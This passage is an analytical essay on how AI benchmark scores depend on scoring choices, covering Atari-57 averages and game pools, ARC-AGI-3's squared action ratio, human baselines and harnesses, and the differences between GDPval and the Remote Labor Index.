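| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100.0% | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 94.3% | 52 |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 3,518% | 1,458% | 94.2% | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 95.1% | 51 |

MuZero, which plans using a learned model of the game, ranks first on the mean and median but last on the capped mean. Agent57 ranks first on the capped mean, third on the mean and fourth on the median. NGU, an agent built to explore, has the lowest mean and median but beats MuZero on the capped mean, although both beat the tester on 51 games. MuZero's capped mean is 10.08 points below 100%, which is equivalent to scoring zero on 5.75 games. All of that shortfall comes from six games, so MuZero must average only about 4% of the tester's level on them,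 while NGU averages about 53% on the six games where it scores below the tester.

A capped mean does not measure how far an agent exceeds the human tester's score, as Fan objects. It also does not reflect how much training the agent needed. Agent57 passed the tester on Skiing, the last game on which it did so, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) compared four averages and recommended normalizing by the world record, a harder baseline, and capping each game's score at that record. Without the cap, a few very high scores can lift an agent's mean above the world record even if it falls short of the record in most games. Fan reports a mean of 154% of the world record for GDI and 126% for Agent57, although GDI had beaten fewer than half the records.

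The choice of average does not always change the ranking. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* compares PPO, MuZero and a newer agent, Dreamer, after much shorter training:

| Agent | Median, tester = 100% | Mean, tester = 100% | Mean, record = 100% | Capped mean, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 180% | 892% | 21% | 21% |
| MuZero | 693% | 3,054% | 66% | 34% |
| Dreamer | 830% | 3,381% | 74% | 38% |

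Dreamer leads and PPO trails on all four measures, but the margins vary. MuZero's score is 3.9 times PPO's on the first measure and 1.6 times on the last. Nearly half of MuZero's uncapped record-normalized mean comes from the portion of its scores above the record.

### One agent, five headlines

Fan's table of raw scores makes it possible to compute several summaries for Rainbow on the same 57 games, with the tester at 100%:

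| Summary | Rainbow | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 874% | Nothing, but five games supply 54% of the total |
| Median | 231% | How far the other games lie above or below the middle one |
| Interquartile mean | 290% | The 14 lowest and 14 highest games |
| Capped mean | 84% | Every lead over the tester |
| Games above the tester | 43 of 57 (75%) | The size of every lead and every shortfall |

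The five dominant games are James Bond, Demon Attack, Asterix, Atlantis and Gopher. For James Bond, Fan's table lists 72.24%, but the raw scores give 7,224%, and the published mean matches the larger figure. The human tester scored 303 points in that game and random play scored 29, so a difference of just 274 points counts as 100%. GDI's James Bond score is 226,717%, which accounts for 41% of its mean of 9,621%.

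A disagreement about one game's random-play score can distort a headline score even more. Fan's table lists random play at 0 in Video Pinball, but Toromanoff and colleagues measured 15,721, close to the human tester's 17,668. Using their figure would raise Rainbow's mean over all 57 games from 874% to about 1,288%. The median, the interquartile mean, the capped mean and the count would stay the same.

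A weakness of the interquartile mean is that it ignores how badly an agent does on its worst games. Rainbow scored below the tester on exactly 14 games, the same 14 that the calculation removes from the bottom. An agent that scored zero on those games and matched Rainbow on the rest would have the same interquartile mean, 290%, but its capped mean would be 75% instead of 84%.

### How many runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean mainly because it is more stable than the median when researchers have only a few training runs. They ran each of five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on the 26 games of Atari 100k, which tests how much an agent learns from two to three hours of play on each game. When they computed the median from small random subsets of those runs, it varied widely.

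The larger experiment suggested that DER may be a better algorithm than OTR, although published figures had ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with itself, using separate sets of runs. Even with 100 runs in each set, the two medians could differ by 20%.

The median was also biased, meaning it came out too high or too low on average. In an invented example, an agent always scores 0.1 on one game and 0.9 on another, and on a third it scores 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Its true averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so the true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the measured median is either 0.1 or 0.4, so it averages 0.25, which is too high. If the agent always scored 0.25 instead of 0.9 on its best game, the true median would still be 0.2, but the measured median would be either 0.1 or 0.25, so it would average 0.175, which is too low.

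For SPR, moving from 5 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over one version of DrQ. The size and direction of this bias differ between algorithms, so it does not cancel out when researchers compare them.

Agarwal and colleagues propose computing error bars with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. With five runs on each of 26 games, the procedure draws five scores at random for every game, allowing repeats, and computes the chosen summary from the 130 scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The intervals are somewhat too narrow with only three runs per game.

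The interquartile mean fits into the same procedure, applied to all 130 scores at once. Because it uses half of the scores instead of one or two in the middle, its intervals are much narrower than the median's. It sorts individual runs, so a game on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails can contribute some of its runs and lose others. (The 290% for Rainbow uses one average score per game, because Fan's table does not give separate runs.)

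They also recommended the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of a target score, to show what the interquartile mean leaves out. Scores above the target count as no shortfall. If the target is human level and no scores are negative, the gap is 100% minus the capped mean, or 16% for Rainbow. The two measures work well together because the interquartile mean describes typical performance and the optimality gap reflects bad failures. Neither rewards an agent for a spectacular score on one game.

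Confidence intervals cannot correct for differences in what researchers report. The CURL results gave the best score reached during training, while others gave the score at the end of training. When DER was also measured by its best score during training, it scored far above CURL, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

### Which games

Researchers use fewer games mainly because training takes so long. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor to train an agent on a single game, and over a year of processor time for all 61. Researchers have therefore used many different sets of games. DQN was tested on 49 games, Atari 100k has 26, and Hafner and colleagues used 55. Hafner and colleagues note that an earlier agent, SimPLe, had been tested on only 36, which SimPLe's developers described as an easier subset.

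Rainbow's scores show what difference the pool makes, again with the tester at 100%:

| Pool | Games above tester | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, 26 games | 23 (88%) | 276% | 1,257% |
| DQN's 49 games | 39 (80%) | 241% | 966% |
| Full set, 57 games | 43 (75%) | 231% | 874% |

Every measure of Rainbow's performance falls as the pool of games grows. The eight games added to DQN's 49 include Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, on which Rainbow did badly. On the 31 games outside Atari 100k, Rainbow beat the human tester on 20, or 65%. Excluding games that an agent cannot begin to learn in two or three hours made sense for Atari 100k, but a score on the remaining games overstates the agent's general ability.

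A small pool can also make an agent look worse. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues picked ten games as a "challenging set", mostly because they need long exploration or reward actions only much later. Rainbow beats the tester on three of the ten and narrowly misses on Beam Rider, at 99.5%. The share of games on which Rainbow beats the tester therefore ranges from 30% to 88%, depending on the published pool.

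In *Atari-5* (2022), Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter used published results from earlier agents to find the five games whose scores best predict an agent's median score over all 57. The predictions came within about 10% of the true median. Five games can predict the median this closely because an agent that does well on one Atari game tends to do well on many others.

A predicted median is often enough for a research group checking whether a change to a familiar kind of agent helped, provided the expected gain is well above 10%. It is not enough for choosing between MuZero and the bandit version of R2D2. Their medians differ by only 1%, and even a perfect prediction of the median would not show that MuZero fails almost completely on six games.

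The prediction is also less reliable for a new kind of agent, because it assumes that scores on different games will be correlated as they were for past agents. Go-Explore, an agent designed for games with rare rewards, did very well on some games that earlier agents had failed at but, according to Fan, failed on Breakout and Boxing, where most agents do well. A prediction based on five games chosen using ordinary agents' scores could be badly wrong for an agent like Go-Explore.

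## ARC-AGI-3: how the human baseline and the scoring curve set the score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player works out a game it has never seen, whereas Atari agents may play a game for years of game time before their scores are recorded. ARC Prize (2026), a nonprofit foundation started by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched the benchmark on 25 March 2026. It has 135 games and doesn't tell players the rules or the goal.

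According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is displayed on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has a series of levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones, and deliberately different from them.

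### From one level to the total

For each level that an agent finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes at no cost to its score. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. The official rule and two simpler ones would give these scores:

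| AI actions | Squared (official) | Unsquared | Completion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Never finishes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter, half or all of the credit, depending on the scoring curve. ARC Prize chose to square the ratio of human to agent actions, which gives a quarter, because it thought half credit was too generous for such inefficient play.

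The table stops at 50 actions because ARC Prize, to save money, cuts an agent off at five times the human number of actions. A level finished after that point would earn less than 4%, so the paper calls the effect on scores negligible. But levels open in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 also loses whatever it might have earned on later levels.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15. An agent that finishes the first four levels therefore gets at most

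(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%

An agent that completes four of a game's five levels would score up to 80% if all levels had equal weight. If it took twice the human number of actions on each of the four, its official score would be 16.7%. ARC Prize gives early levels little weight because they serve as tutorials and because a player can sometimes get through them by luck.

An agent that beats the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but its score for the game is capped at the weighted share of levels it finished. Without that cap, an agent that played very fast on four levels out of five could score 76.7%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

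### The revision of April 2026

The rules at launch were stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the second-best of ten first-time players set the baseline and that scores were capped at 100% per level. Under those rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok-4.20 0%.

Within a month, ARC Prize had changed both rules. The baseline became the median player, and the level cap rose to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky run by the second-best player could therefore set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one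 would still score below 100%.

ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. The published scores of the four launch models moved by less than that. The April version of the paper lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok at 0.10%. A more lenient rule cannot by itself explain why Opus overtook Gemini and GPT-5.4's score fell, so the runs or something else about the test must have changed too. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

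A new baseline could hardly have helped these models, because an unfinished level scores zero whoever the human is. Take an invented five-level game in which the second-best player needs 10 actions on every level and the median player needs 14:

| Invented agent | Launch rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes only level 1, in 28 actions | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Finishes all five levels, in 14 actions each | 51% | 100% |
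| Finishes all five levels, in 7 actions each | 100% | 100% |

The first agent's score doubles, a gain of less than one point. The second agent gains 49 points without playing any differently. The third is so far ahead of both humans that its score is the same whichever one sets the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for agents that finish most levels at roughly human speed, and no AI model was close to that in April 2026.

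The two baselines also often come from the same person. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finish a level, but second place if only two or three do. Only two or three people finished the last level in 5 of the 25 public games. If the launch rule also ranked players level by level, it gave the same baseline for those levels.

Because of the higher cap, a score of 100% no longer strictly means that an AI matched or beat the median human on every level, as ARC Prize says it does. In a six-level game, an agent that scores 115% on each of the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the human on the last one and still get 100%. The paper's equation would allow even more extra actions, because it caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 132%. The agent could then take more than twice as many actions as the human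 on the last level. The equation is probably a slip, since the paper's own text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.

### Did the curve create the gap?

The contrast between "humans 100%" and "AI below 1%" annoyed some readers. The LessWrong user momom2 described it as "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its method to get a striking result. momom2 argued that the squared formula and the heavy weights on late levels push down every score below human level, while the caps hide anything above it. momom2 also thought the baseline was noisy, since it seemed close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others. momom2 was criticizing the revised rules, but the first two objections apply even more strongly to the launch version.

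ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human number of actions, so with the square, any level it finishes earns at least 4%. Removing the square can therefore multiply a score by at most five, and giving full credit for every finished level can multiply it by at most 25. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would rise to at most 2.5% or 12.5%, and it would reach those figures only if it had used all the allowed actions on each level it finished.

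The weights also lower the score of an agent that completes only the early levels. An agent that finishes only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, gets 4.8% for that game, whereas equal weights would give it 16.7%. The critics are right that the formula made weak play look even weaker, but the models that scored below 1% had not played well, since they left most of the levels unfinished.

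### Who "100% human" describes

The stronger objection is to the human side of the comparison. ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It accepted a game only if at least two people, usually out of ten, finished it. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that someone can solve each game, but it may be a different person each time, as with the Atari world records.

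In the public set, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

ARC Prize takes the median for each level only among the people who finished that level. Of the 14 people who tried the game bp35, two finished its last level, and the slower of them counts as the median player. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player among everyone who tried would not have reached the end. This selection is strongest on the late levels, which fewer people reach and which carry the most weight.

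A typical participant would therefore score far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. momom2 had complained that the ARC-AGI-3 paper did not analyse average human performance, and roughly estimated it at 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs.

ARC Prize's table of public replays narrows that range. It lists how many levels people completed in the ten best plays of each game, and a player's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In the seven-level game vc33, for example, six of the ten players finished every level, so their maximum score is 100%. The other four finished six, three, two and zero levels, which limits their scores to 75%, 21%, 11% and 0%. The average maximum for vc33 is therefore 71%. The same calculation for all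 25 games gives an average maximum of 59% to 64%, a range rather than a single figure because the table omits plays outside the top ten.

So the average person could not have scored more than 64% on the public games, even by matching the baseline on every level they finished. If OpenAI's 48% is right, taking more actions than the baseline lowered people's average score by another 11 to 16 points. An AI that scored 50% would do about as well as the average tester, although on ARC Prize's scale it would be only halfway to "human".

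This average probably understates what people can do. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although participants had 20 minutes before staff prompted them to finish. They earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one. More patient players would have finished more levels. But people would probably do worse on the semi-private games, which are harder and supply most of the published AI scores.

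Human performance on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, could also mean two different things. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* notes that each task was solved by at least two people, but that the average person scored 60%. The first result shows that the tasks are fair, but an AI's average should be compared with the 60%.

### The software around the model

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the grid, keeps its memory and carries out its moves. At launch ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with no tools and a prompt of a few sentences. Chollet argued that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so a generally intelligent system should not need any either.

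The paper supports this policy with an early test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to games their builders have not seen. But TR87 is not one of the three games the paper names as targets, so the harness seems to have carried over to one unseen game and failed on another.

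In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

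Chollet accepted those settings because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting each company use its own settings creates a "potential parity issue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The claim in that headline relies on a poor comparison, since Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was a verified score on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which never uses the public set.

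Harnesses designed for the benchmark raised scores much more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6, this method scored 95.35% on the public games. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This inflates the figure somewhat, but it cannot account for most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

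### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

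| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's worst score with the adapter is 34 points above its best score without it. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points without the adapter but hardly at all with it, and the small differences that remain follow no clear pattern and may be chance. The 99.9% is the best of six results, though the other five are close to it.

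OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. Many reports then compared this with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this mistake too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, this is more impressive than beating the median participant would be. The choice of human baseline also matters fairly little here, because an agent that needs half the baseline's actions would still get full marks on a level if the baseline player had used a third fewer actions.

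ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved. The squared formula matters less for an agent like this, because it either finishes a level quickly or doesn't finish it. If Astra also played this way in the Standard harness, its 62.7% is close to the weighted share of levels it finished, and an unsquared formula would give nearly the same score.

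The result depends on counting actions. The paper lists several resources an intelligent player might save, including time and computing power, and calls using actions to represent them all an "opinionated decision". Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that a person's attempt at a game cost $12.78 before bonuses. At the public set's 42% success rate, that is roughly $30 per finished game, plus the $5 bonus. If the same squared formula used dollars instead of actions, Astra would score about 1%. That figure deserves little weight, because most of the human cost pays for people's time and AI prices may fall quickly. But it is as extreme as the launch scores were, even though Astra won almost every game.

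### November 2026

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with its adapter. The Standard scores for the two November models and for Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for GPT-6 Astra's.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
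| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's table does not list the harness for each score, but 97.7% is so far above Fable's Standard score that it presumably comes from an adapter.

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapters. The four models are spread over 31 points with the Standard harness but only 2.5 with the adapters, so the adapter scores don't separate the best models very well.

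ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same simple interface, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because human testers, though they had no notepad, did not forget their reasoning after every move. Its results would also be more useful to a buyer choosing between models, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

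Neither score shows whether a model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize says it warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of problems outside a game. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

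## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two samples of professional work

Success at games is weak evidence of how much paid work an agent could do. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers tried to measure that directly, and the best AI scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks report the share of tasks on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, though they define that threshold slightly differently.

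The higher score comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on office tasks such as preparing a price quote for a client. The lower score comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It tested six agents on freelance projects such as animating an advertisement or redesigning a bathroom.

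GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), but on only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Because the model was the same, the gap must come mostly from differences in the tasks, the judging and the harness.

### Who chose the tasks

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, it chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To decide which occupations qualified as digital, it had an AI model classify their listed duties and set the threshold at 60% digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, modelled on their own work. Human judges scored five tasks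 per occupation, or 220 of the 1,320.

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that need physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for each piece of past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and filtered the collection, which left 240 projects in 23 categories.

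| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Tasks that people judged | 220 | 240 |
| Human time, median | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Human time, mean | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, graphics, audio |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators, majority of three |
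| Ties | Count as successes | Count as successes |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

GDPval's mean time is uncertain, since the paper also gives 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the same 220 tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related freelance categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them "would not provide much information". That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers any estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Manus, a commercial agent, scored 2.5% by completing 6 of 240 projects. The 23 included categories average about 10.4 projects each, so the three excluded writing categories might have added 31. If Manus had completed all 31, it would have scored 37 / 271 = 13.7%.

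### Why the scores are so far apart

Both teams chose self-contained tasks that came with all the necessary instructions and files. This choice probably raised both scores and explains little of the difference between them.

Task length is a more obvious possible explanation, because the freelance projects take people two or three times as long as GDPval's tasks, but the evidence for it is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In July 2026, however, the freelance benchmark's developers found no such decline. Success rates in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are flat or rise slightly as human completion time increases. Agents finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

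Nor is the freelance rule plainly stricter. An evaluator passes a project if it satisfies the brief as well as the human's version and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to forgive an omission if the human's version had a similar one. On GDPval, an AI's work can be perfectly usable and still lose because the expert's is better. When OpenAI asked other experts to look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that sample is typical, and everything that won or tied was usable, then GPT-5 produced usable work in about

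38.8% + 0.71 × 61.2% = 82%

of comparisons. A rule based on usability would have more than doubled its score.

The freelance failures were also so severe that a more lenient rule would have passed few of them. Evaluators found that 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some agents submitted eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. GDPval's judges would presumably have rejected these too.

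The remaining differences are the kind of work and the tools for doing it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes GDPval as mostly research and writing, and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as mostly multimedia. In those projects, an agent has to produce something like an animation or a building plan, then open it and notice what is wrong. The index's harness made this harder. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run programs such as Photoshop, while others had to generate video with a separate model, whose mistakes carried over into their work. Agents also initially had only one hour by default for projects that took people an average of 29 hours.

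The harness cannot be the main cause, however. Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, learned from the developers that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and better software, and it still scored only about 4%. The most likely explanation is that models in 2025 were far better at documents than at visual and audio work, and that GDPval sampled mostly documents while the Remote Labor Index sampled mostly visual and audio work.

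GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. For a user whose work was split evenly between the two kinds of task, its average score would be about 37%, and other mixes could give any score between 2.5% and 70.9%.

### How far to trust the judges

On GDPval, experts who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed about 71% of the time and took over an hour on each comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, freelance evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although they spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison.

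The higher agreement is less impressive because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, and two of them reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can only rule out an error rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, and 6% is more than twice the best agent's score.

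### What a tie is worth

The GDPval paper gives Opus 4.1's 47.6% as a combined rate for wins and ties, and shows the split only in a chart. OpenAI later published the split for three of its own models:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties (the difference) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

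From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline score rose by 32 points, but clear wins rose by only 14. More than half of the improvement came from ties, which became six times as common. The model's work may have moved closer to the experts', or the judges may have used the tie option more freely; OpenAI doesn't say which. The third score, labelled "no ties", is about midway between the other two, as it would be if judges had to choose a winner and split their former ties roughly evenly.

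Ties also change what counts as parity. If an AI and a professional are equally good, each wins half of the comparisons that are not ties, so with a tie rate of *t* the AI's win-or-tie rate is

(1 + *t*) / 2

At GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie rate, wins equal losses at a headline score of 60.6%, not 50%. An AI with the same tie rate and a headline score of 50% would win 29% of comparisons and lose 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was well above parity, with 49.8% wins and 29.1% losses, so OpenAI's claim that it performed at or above expert level on these tasks holds under any of the tie rules. Opus 4.1's headline score of 47.6% was below parity whatever its tie rate.

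Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties as successes because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's version. This makes sense for judging whether AI could replace the human's output, but clear wins provide extra information for ranking models. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3 points on the headline score and by 10 points on clear wins.

Mazeika and colleagues do not report wins and ties separately. This omission hardly mattered at first, since removing ties could lower a score of 2.5% by at most 2.5 points, but it matters much more as scores rise.

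### Weighting by wages, price and hours

GDPval gives each of its 44 occupations the same weight, 2.3%. By the paper's figures, general and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, so weighting by total wages would give the managers 265 times as much weight as concierges. Five occupations (these managers, registered nurses, software developers, financial managers and lawyers) account for 44% of the wages but 11% of the tasks.

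The effect on the headline score depends on how well the AI does in those five occupations. The paper shows results by occupation only in a chart, so the success rates used here for those five are invented. With an overall score of 47.6%, Opus 4.1 would have a wage-weighted score of 41% if it succeeded on 30% of the tasks in those occupations, and 54% if it succeeded on 65%.

The real shift may be smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues name government, retail and wholesale trade as examples of sectors where the best models came close to parity. These three account for 32% of the occupations and 32% of the wages. They also produce 31% of the nine sectors' combined output, so weighting by GDP would change little at the sector level either.

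Weighting GDPval tasks by their length in hours would lower the scores, because models did worse on long tasks. Based on the published quartiles, the shortest quarter of the tasks, which took up to 2.4 hours each, would carry at most 6% of the weight, and the longest quarter, which took 10 hours or more each, would carry at least 54%.

For the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues publish a second score in dollars, using the price of the human's work:

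| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Weighting projects by dollar value cuts every agent's score by at least half, because the agents completed cheaper projects than average, and it moves GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4. But it also gives one project a large influence. The most expensive project cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the total, so an agent that completed only that project would have beaten all six agents. Weighting by hours would leave the July 2026 scores about the same or raise them slightly, because success did not fall with project length.

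Mazeika and colleagues give no success rates by category. Weighting the 23 categories equally could make small ones count for much more. An agent that completed every project in a category of three would gain 1.3 points under the current rule and 4.3 points under equal weights.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals for these scores. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for Fable 5 and 6 for Fable 5.2, so chance in the choice of projects cannot explain the rise.

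But part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from changes to the harness. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the two other new models, because Fable 5 cost more per word. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on the 218 projects attempted before US export controls interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the score would have been 14.6% if the other 22 projects had all failed.

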